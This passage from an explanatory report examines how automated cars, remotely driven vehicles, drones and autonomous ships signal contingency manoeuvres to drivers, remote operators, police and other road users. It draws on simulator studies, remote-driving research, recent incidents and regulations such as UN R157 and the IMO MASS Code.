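| Pull over | Has the car checked the space it is moving into? | Have we arrived, or has something failed? | Is the shoulder clear and wide enough? | Is it responding to my signal, or has it broken down? |
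| Continue to a safe place | How long will it keep driving, and will it need me? | Where are we going? | How far can it go with this fault? | Why hasn't it stopped? |

The officer's last question could easily cause trouble, because from outside, a car with a failed sensor heading for the next lay-by looks much like one that has ignored an order to stop.

The person in the driver's seat may also be unsure whose job it is to stop the car. On SAE International's automation scale, the person in a Level 3 car must take over when the car requests it, although some Level 3 cars can also stop themselves. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. Karakaya cites research by Homans and colleagues in which drivers mainly distinguished three kinds of automation (low, medium and high), with Levels 3 and 4 in different groups. Because cars at both levels can stop themselves, the manoeuvre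 doesn't clearly belong to either group.

The name may add to the confusion. While working on his thesis, Karakaya came across the belief that the car would defuse any situation and leave the driver with nothing to do. He thinks the words "minimal risk" encourage this belief, and one of the alternatives he suggests is "Driver Fallback Maneuver", which mentions the driver.

### Drivers who overrode a safe stop

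Karakaya ran four studies at the Technical University of Munich with Klaus Bengler, a professor of ergonomics. In the first, 49 people watched videos of a car on a three-lane motorway and judged different ways of dealing with an obstacle. They preferred changing lanes to stopping, and the left lane to the right. When the car started in the right-hand lane, about 12 per cent chose to stop in that lane and about 37 per cent chose to stop on the shoulder.

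The experiment with 56 people came next and used a moving simulator. The car drove itself at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane while the participant did a task on a hand-held screen. Twice in 25 minutes, the car detected a broken-down vehicle 200 metres ahead, which it would reach in nine seconds. Two beeps sounded, and a voice announced either an automated stop in the lane or an automated evasive manoeuvre to the right, which ended on the shoulder. The dashboard showed the same information. The announcement ended after about three seconds, and the manoeuvre began.

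The simulated car made no mistakes, so none of the interventions were needed for safety. Misunderstood messages are unlikely to explain them, because Karakaya and Bengler had quizzed participants on the messages beforehand and corrected wrong answers. On average, people first intervened about six seconds after the announcement began, by which time they had heard all of it.

Of the 28 participants with normal controls, 20 intervened at least once. For the other 28, the researchers disconnected the pedals but left the steering wheel working, but with strong resistance, because an unresponsive wheel might have looked like a fault. Sixteen participants in this group still intervened.

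Almost everyone who intervened steered left to overtake the obstacle, and some did not notice traffic approaching from behind. One collision occurred with normal controls and three with the pedals disconnected. Four collisions are too few to prove that partial blocking is more dangerous, but a driver who can steer into the next lane and cannot brake or accelerate there has few ways to avoid a collision. Karakaya concludes that a car that blocks the driver's input should block the steering wheel and both pedals.

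A car that locks the controls while stopping itself should also tell the driver that it has done so. The Watchkeeper pilot cut his engine two seconds after an abort command that seemed to do nothing, and a driver could similarly mistake an unresponsive brake pedal for a fault.

German driving rules may partly explain the preference for overtaking. All the participants had learned to use the shoulder only in an accident or emergency, and they did not seem to regard the situation as one. Drivers in a country with looser rules might have accepted the shoulder more readily.

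The car's last message caused a further problem because it told drivers to continue manually after the stop without advising them how. Most drivers then pulled out from a standstill into the middle lane, where traffic was moving at motorway speed. Many did this even when the car had stopped on the shoulder, where they could have driven slowly past the obstacle.

### Showing the planned path

If drivers intervene because they disagree with the manoeuvre, showing them more detail about it may not help. Karakaya and Bengler's next experiment gives some evidence on this. Thirty-six people drove in a fixed simulator with a head-up display whose graphics seemed to lie on the road. Blue arrows marked the car's planned path onto the shoulder, and brackets marked the obstacle.

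In one of the two drives, the display also recommended what to do if the driver chose to take over. A green strip covered the middle lane when it was free. When other cars occupied it, a red line marked the lane as blocked and the display recommended the shoulder. The researchers had told all the drivers that taking over was voluntary.

| Result | Path only | Path and recommendation |
|---|---|---|
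| Took over when the middle lane was free | 22 of 35 | 25 of 36 |
| Took over when the middle lane was occupied | 10 of 35 | 14 of 36 |
| – and overtook on the left | 7 | 3 |
| – and overtook on the right | 2 | 4 |
| – and stopped on the shoulder | 1 | 7 |
| Takeovers with a dangerous result, both situations | 6 of 32 | 4 of 39 |

(The dangerous results were collisions, steering too far into another lane or onto the grass, and intervening after the car had started its manoeuvre.)

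More people took over with the recommendations than without them, though the differences could be due to chance. With the recommendations, fewer drivers tried to overtake through the occupied lane. Seven of the 14 who took over in that situation manually performed the manoeuvre the car was about to make.

Some of these takeovers were not needless in the same sense as before. When the middle lane was free, the display showed two plans at once, with blue arrows leading right and a green strip leading left, and a driver could reasonably have taken the green strip as a suggestion to take over. But participants said they took over to follow the recommendation only 3 times out of 37, and because they disagreed with the car's plan 26 times.

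The message "DO NOT INTERVENE!" also came too late for nearly everyone it was meant for. It appeared in red once the car had begun its manoeuvre, about six and a half seconds after the first beep. The drivers who took over did so after about four seconds on average, and nine of them acted before the voice had finished speaking.

The recommendations made the drives feel slightly easier, with an average workload of 22 out of 100 compared with 26. Karakaya also reports a positive effect on trust, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the trust questionnaire's six subscales, understanding and predictability, rose significantly, from 3.9 to 4.1 out of 5. The subscale for trust itself did not change significantly. With six one-sided tests, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

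### Inviting the driver, or locking the controls

Karakaya used these results to derive a "Transition Protocol", in which the information given to the driver depends on whether the left lane is free.

1. If the lane is free, the car announces its manoeuvre, shows its path, and tells the driver that overtaking on the left is safe. The driver has five seconds to take over.
2. If the driver does nothing, the car removes the recommendation, locks the controls if it can, and tells the driver not to intervene. It stops on the shoulder, or in its lane if there is no usable shoulder.
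3. If the lane is occupied, the car does not invite the driver to take over. It announces the manoeuvre and locks the controls at once. A car that cannot lock them shows that the lane is blocked and recommends a safer action.
4. After stopping, the car helps the driver rejoin the traffic.

The driver's most pressing question is "Should I do something?", and the protocol gives a yes or no answer that depends on the traffic. It covers unexpected obstacles on motorways when the car is in the right-hand lane. Karakaya did not test the protocol as a whole. His participants were mostly young men, and they drove in good weather and light traffic.

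A larger difficulty is that the simulated car never made an error. The experiments could measure how many collisions drivers caused by intervening, but not how many they might have prevented if the car had misjudged the shoulder or missed another vehicle. Locking the controls is safer if the car never makes such errors. To decide whether it is safer in a real car, engineers would need to know how often the manoeuvre goes wrong.

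Giving drivers almost no notice can also prevent interventions. Karakaya describes an urban simulator study by Feierle and colleagues in which the car showed an unobtrusive message 0.7 seconds before braking very hard, and nobody intervened. This may suit an emergency in which the driver could not help. But like locking the controls, it removes the driver's chance to correct a mistake.

Telling people about the function before the drive may have a drawback too. In a study by Ichinose and colleagues, which Karakaya also reviews, every driver had to take over before some roadworks. Three of the 14 who knew their car had a minimal risk manoeuvre crashed, compared with one of the 14 who did not know. The numbers are very small, but Ichinose and colleagues think the informed drivers were less ready to act. If so, a car should make clear when the driver cannot count on the manoeuvre.

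### When a remotely driven car loses its driver

Some companies run cars that a person in an office steers and brakes over a mobile network. Such a car may be unable to drive itself, so if the connection fails, the obvious response is to brake to a standstill at once. Many current designs do this.

Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, argue that a car that brakes suddenly when it loses its connection can cause a rear-end collision. Drivers can normally see a reason for sudden braking, such as a red light or a child in the road, and often anticipate it. They can't see a lost connection, so the driver behind may start to react only after the brake lights come on, when the car is already slowing.

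If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap between them must be at least:

gap = speed × reaction time of the driver behind

At 50 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to react travels about 28 metres in that time, and many people follow more closely than that in town. Brettin and colleagues took about 186,000 starting situations from drone recordings of a straight urban road. In each, they simulated the front car losing its connection and braking, and checked whether the car behind would hit it.

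They used two models of the driver behind. In one, the driver brakes at a constant rate after the reaction time. In the other, which comes from research on traffic flow, the driver adjusts speed more gradually. The ranges below give the results of both models.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions if the front car brakes firmly | Collisions if it brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8–9% | 1% |
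| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These figures are shares of the starting situations, not crash rates. Every situation already had a car close behind, and many were nearly identical, recorded from the same pair of cars. The simulation also leaves out how often connections fail. The higher figures come from the traffic-flow model, which was not designed to predict collisions. But even the lower figures are good evidence that immediate braking is not always safe.

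Gentler braking gives the driver behind more time, but the car then travels further with nobody in control. From 50 km/h, it takes about four seconds and 28 metres to stop with the firm braking used in the simulation, and about eight seconds and 57 metres with the gentler braking. During those eight seconds, it could leave its lane or hit something in front. Automatic emergency braking cannot replace a driver because it reacts only to an imminent collision. Lane-keeping assistance needs supervision, and the person who would supervise it has just lost contact with the car.

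The remote driver can't do anything useful after the connection fails, so the information has to come earlier. Another group of researchers at the Technical University of Munich has proposed a "free corridor", which Brettin and colleagues discuss. The remote driver's screen continuously shows the path the car would follow if the connection dropped at that moment, and the driver has to keep that path clear. The driver therefore gets intent information before any contingency procedure starts.

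The length of the corridor is hard to choose. A long one may be impossible to keep clear on a street with parked cars or roadworks, while a short one requires hard braking, which brings back the risk of being hit from behind. The corridor also shows the road only as it is now, so a pedestrian hidden behind a van could still step into it.

### Advice from a person who isn't driving

Driverless taxis more often use remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice while its own software continues to steer and brake. For example, the assistant might click points on a map for the car to follow. A lost connection is less serious if the car can still drive or stop safely by itself. But cars usually request help in situations their software cannot manage.

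Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, work through such a case:

1. A driverless car reaches roadworks that its software cannot handle.
2. It calls a remote operator.
3. The operator guides it through.
4. The operator hands control back on the far side.

If the connection fails during the third step, the operator cannot help, and the car is in conditions its software was not designed for. It may be unable to carry out a proper minimal risk manoeuvre, and could brake hard in front of other traffic or hit a construction worker.

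Brettin and colleagues propose a stricter rule for where a car may use remote help. A company would allow it only where the car could still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection, using a separate system built for that purpose, rather than deciding mainly on network quality. The remote assistant would benefit from seeing the same limit on the screen. Before sending a car into roadworks, the assistant needs to know whether the car could stop safely halfway through, and whether it would stop in the lane or pull over.

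Even a working connection is of little use if too few people are available to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, sent requests for confirmation at dark junctions. The requests spiked, and replies were delayed. The incident shows that the channel between the cars and the staff had limited capacity, and that one event could make many cars use it at once. It does not show that anyone misunderstood what the cars were doing.

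Such a delay can grow quickly. Suppose 30 assistants each need 20 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 90 a minute. On a normal evening, with 20 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. If 300 cars send a request at the same moment, the last one waits three minutes and 20 seconds for its answer. If cars reach another dark junction soon after the first, the queue may not clear at all.

The people around each car need to know why it has stopped. A message such as "Waiting for a remote check, about three minutes" would help a passenger decide whether to stay. The remote assistant needs to know how old the request is, because a junction that was clear when the car sent its picture may be full when the answer arrives.

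Applying one answer to every dark junction in a district would shorten the queue, as a combined message would for the ten drones in the previous section. But a wrong answer would then reach every car, so the assistants would need a way to exclude some junctions, such as those where police were directing traffic.

### People outside the car

Other drivers have to cope with the manoeuvre without any message from inside the car. In Karakaya and Bengler's fourth study, 35 people drove a simulated car near automated ones that reacted to an obstacle in one of three ways. Participants coped best when the automated car stopped on the shoulder, less well when it swerved left (as if its driver had taken over), and worst when it stopped in its lane. The order was the same whether participants were behind the automated car or in the next lane.

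So the stop in lane was the hardest manoeuvre for everyone else, although it is the simplest for the car. Warning the driver behind earlier might help. In the head-up display experiment, the car announced the manoeuvre to its own driver several seconds before starting it, but switched on its hazard lights only after it had stopped. Switching them on with the announcement would give the driver behind the same notice, but would not show which way the car was going to move.

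Police officers also give instructions to automated cars, but they have little way of telling whether a car has registered an instruction. A human driver can nod, but when the driver's seat is empty, the officer can judge only by the car's movement.

In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall to improve how its cars respond to officers directing traffic at junctions, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall came after a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, presumably blocking the car's view. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November. If a car displayed the instruction it was following, such as "stopped by officer", the officer could see when it stopped following that instruction.

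On the same day, a Waymo car met California Highway Patrol vehicles carrying out a traffic break, in which officers use their vehicles to slow or hold back the traffic behind them. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that video shows the car trying to get past them. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. The state said it imposed the ban because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, so the ban is not evidence about what officers could see or had been told.

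An officer or passer-by who approaches a stopped car most needs to know whether it will move again. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. After the impact, it began to pull over and dragged her along the road. Pulling over is usually better than standing in traffic, but not when someone is trapped by the car. A remote assistant could have prevented the second movement only if they had been able to see the pedestrian and hold the car still before it set off.

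Bystanders could not tell from hazard lights whether such a movement was coming. A separate signal that the car had disabled its motor would be more useful, provided they knew what it meant.

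## What do current rules require systems to tell their operators?

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires some automated cars to stay where they stopped at the end of a minimal risk manoeuvre until a person moves them. The car must also signal the manoeuvre to its driver, but it doesn't have to show where it will stop or how soon the manoeuvre will start. Similarly, rules for drones and ships generally ensure that somebody learns that a contingency procedure has started, but rarely when its next step will come.

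### Cars: four seconds, then ten

Regulation No. 157 (R157) is a binding standard for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. It came into force in January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

Suppose a car driving itself at 100 km/h detects roadworks it cannot handle. If the driver does not respond, the version of R157 that took effect in January 2023 leads to the following sequence.

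1. At 0 seconds, the car issues a "transition demand", a request to take over. It has to use a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. It also has to stop showing films or other entertainment on its built-in screens.
2. By 4 seconds, it has to escalate the warning and include a vibration.
3. At 10 seconds at the earliest, it starts the minimal risk manoeuvre, with a visual signal, a sound or vibration, and its hazard lights. By then it has travelled about 280 metres.
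4. At 13 seconds at the earliest, in most cases, it can begin changing lanes to reach the shoulder. Its indicators replace the hazard lights during the lane change.
5. If it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s², the strongest braking it should normally use, it stops about 17 seconds after the first warning.

R157 is most specific about how the car shows the driver its mode. A symbol must show that the system is active, and a second indication near the driver's line of sight must change when the transition demand begins. The requirements for explaining the demand are weaker. The car must signal a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation, but the list of information it must give the driver doesn't include other reasons, such as roadworks or bad weather.

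The list doesn't include the stopping place either. The car has to choose the least risky place available, which could be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane. Karakaya's simulator studies showed that drivers often intervene because they disagree with that choice.

The 10 seconds are a minimum, and the regulation sets no maximum. A driver who knows the regulation still can't tell whether the car will start its manoeuvre after 10 seconds or after 15. After a severe failure, it may start immediately.

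R157 also limits a car's ability to lock its controls. A firm enough steering input must normally override the system, but the car may weaken or suppress the input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. Karakaya's proposed protocol goes further and would lock the controls whenever the next lane was occupied.

People outside the car get earlier notice than in Karakaya's experiment, where the hazard lights came on only after the car had stopped. But a police officer could not tell from the lights whether a stopped car may drive on later. A car that stops behind an obstacle while still asking its driver to take over must switch on its hazard lights within five seconds, and it may drive on later. A car that has completed its manoeuvre shows the same lights but must stay where it is.

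R157 is written for cars with a driver. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, so the regulation doesn't fit a driverless taxi with a remote assistant. The UN has since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems. Some countries also have their own binding rules. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless cars to have a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle must supply the data the supervisor needs to judge a proposal.

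### Ships: a fallback state and a written plan

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* has applied since 1 July, but it is not mandatory, and it uses "should" where R157 uses "shall". IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

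In the code, a ship's "operational envelope" is the range of conditions in which it can operate safely. If something fails but the ship can stay within its envelope, it is in a "degraded state". If it can't, it should enter a "fallback state" chosen in advance, which doesn't have to mean stopping. A "contingency plan" covers situations that the ship's fallback states can't handle. In the terms used for drones and cars, the response that takes a ship into its fallback state and the contingency plan are both contingency procedures.

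A ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it is entering a fallback state and while it remains in one. The code's examples of alerts also cover:

- a ship that needs to enter a fallback state
- a ship that has left its envelope and cannot enter a fallback state
- a critical system that is about to exceed its limits
- a failure at the remote operations centre itself

The second of these alerts covers the problem at Nogales, where the Predator could not make its automatic climb. The alert would have helped the crew only if it had arrived before they shut down the control station.

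Alerts should give operators enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do, and the display should show the cause on request. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert. Remote operators should also know the state of the connection, which systems they can control, and which location currently has control. This would help prevent an operator ashore from steering a ship that somebody on board has already taken over.

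The code's most useful provision for predicting a ship's next action may be the record that comes with each ship's safety certificate. It lists every fallback state, the conditions for entering it and the planned response. If there are several fallback states, the record should also give the order in which the ship would use them. A copy goes with the certificate of the remote operations centre, so the operators there have a written plan even when the connection fails. An analyst could use the record as a first draft of the machine model in Degani and Heymann's test, though it has no column for timers.

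The plan matters most when a lost connection triggers the ship's fallback state, because the ship's notification may never reach the remote operators on shore. They can see that the connection has failed and look up the planned response, but they can't confirm that the ship is carrying it out.

The code also sets no time limits for any of this information. Operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take over, and information should be "timely". The company should keep the ship's data logs for at least 30 days, but this will help investigators afterwards, not operators while the ship is slowing down.

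### Drones: more for the controller than for the pilot

ICAO's standards for the control link do not apply yet. They define the waiting time before a lost-link procedure starts, though this time can vary between flights.

The American and British rules already in use mainly concern what air traffic controllers receive. The minimum contents of an American lost-link procedure, together with transponder code 7400, cover three of the five things controllers told FAA researchers they want to know. The other two are how long the link will have been down before the code appears, and how long after that the drone will first manoeuvre. FAA researchers have recommended times for delivering the route and starting the first turn, but these are not binding.

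In the United Kingdom, how much controllers know about timing depends on the company's briefing before the flight.

A controller could predict much more from the code alone if most drones followed a common procedure based on RTCA's DO-400 guidance. But guidance from a standards body is not binding until a regulator adopts it or makes it a condition of approval.

The largest pending change is the FAA's Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, proposed in August 2025. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that the FAA then reopened comments until 11 February 2026 on right of way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible. The final version went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there in early December. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives the FAA's legal deadline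 as 7 December.

Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. This would give their pilots a new reason to care what a drone does after losing its link. AVweb also notes that the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

### The rules compared

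| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Current mode | Reason | Next action | Time to next action | Measurable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO link standards | Adopted in 2021, start reportedly postponed to November 2028 | Defines when lost link begins and ends | Covers only the link | Left to each flight's plan | Waiting time can vary by flight | No single value |
| FAA lost-link provisions | In use | Code 7400, shown to controllers | Only that the link is lost | Route and altitudes, given to controllers | Not among the minimum contents | None in the minimum contents |
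| UK rules on code 7400 | In use since 7 May 2026 | Code 7400 and the pilot's call | State of the link | Briefed before the flight | Depends on the briefing | No common figure |
| United Nations Regulation No. 157 | In force, binding | Yes, shown to the driver | Failures only | Manoeuvre signalled when it starts, stopping place not listed | No countdown listed | Escalation by 4 s, manoeuvre normally after at least 10 s |
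| IMO MASS Code | In effect, not mandatory | Yes, including fallback states | Cause of an alert, on request | Consequences in the alert, planned response in the ship's record | Not specified | None for feedback to operators |

### Should regulators specify the display?

All three sectors have rules that call for predictable behaviour or clear information but do not specify what the screen should look like. The FAA's definition of lost link assumes that the aircraft will perform a "predictable or planned" manoeuvre. R157 requires lane changes to be predictable for other road users. The MASS Code calls for "unambiguous" information. Manufacturers have considerable freedom in how they achieve this, though they may have to convince an approval authority that the design works.

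One argument for this freedom is that detailed rules can become outdated. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the US Department of Transportation, said the department did not want to make the drone rule so prescriptive that it would be "tied in knots" when new technology arrived, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. He was talking about the rule in general, but the argument also applies to displays. A regulation written for one pilot and one drone could require ten separate messages from ten drones, even where one combined message would work better.

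Regulators may also not yet know enough to choose a good design. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* acknowledges that few fully crewless or remotely operated ships exist. In the convoy experiment described earlier, adding the age of a report to an explanation made people accept more wrong advice, so a regulator who required that detail because it seemed useful could have made the display worse.

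Leaving so much open may allow a weak display to be approved. Suppose a ship's screen shows "Fallback state 2 active". This notifies the operator, and the ship's record explains what state 2 means. One national authority might accept it, while another might decide that the message doesn't explain the consequences well enough. The wording of the code could support either decision. An operator who moved to another company's ships might then have to learn new messages for the same situations, most of which would rarely occur.

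The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) contrasts the code's broad goals with the specific rules that ships already follow for equipment such as lifeboats. But a rule can be specific about performance without prescribing a design. R157, for example, sets limits of four and ten seconds but lets manufacturers choose the sounds and most of the graphics.

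A regulator could set a similar requirement for understanding, for example that at least 90 per cent of trained operators can name the vehicle's next action, and roughly when it will happen, within ten seconds of an alert. If all 29 operators in a test succeeded, the manufacturer could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate was above 90 per cent, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. This assumes that the 29 are typical of the people who will do the job. The test would also make the display look better than it is if the operators expected a failure.

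Software updates would also be a problem, because a new timer or branch could invalidate an old test result. Under the MASS Code, when a ship's software changes, the company should already re-evaluate its description of how the ship operates. An authority could then ask for a new test if the update changes what the ship does in a fallback state.
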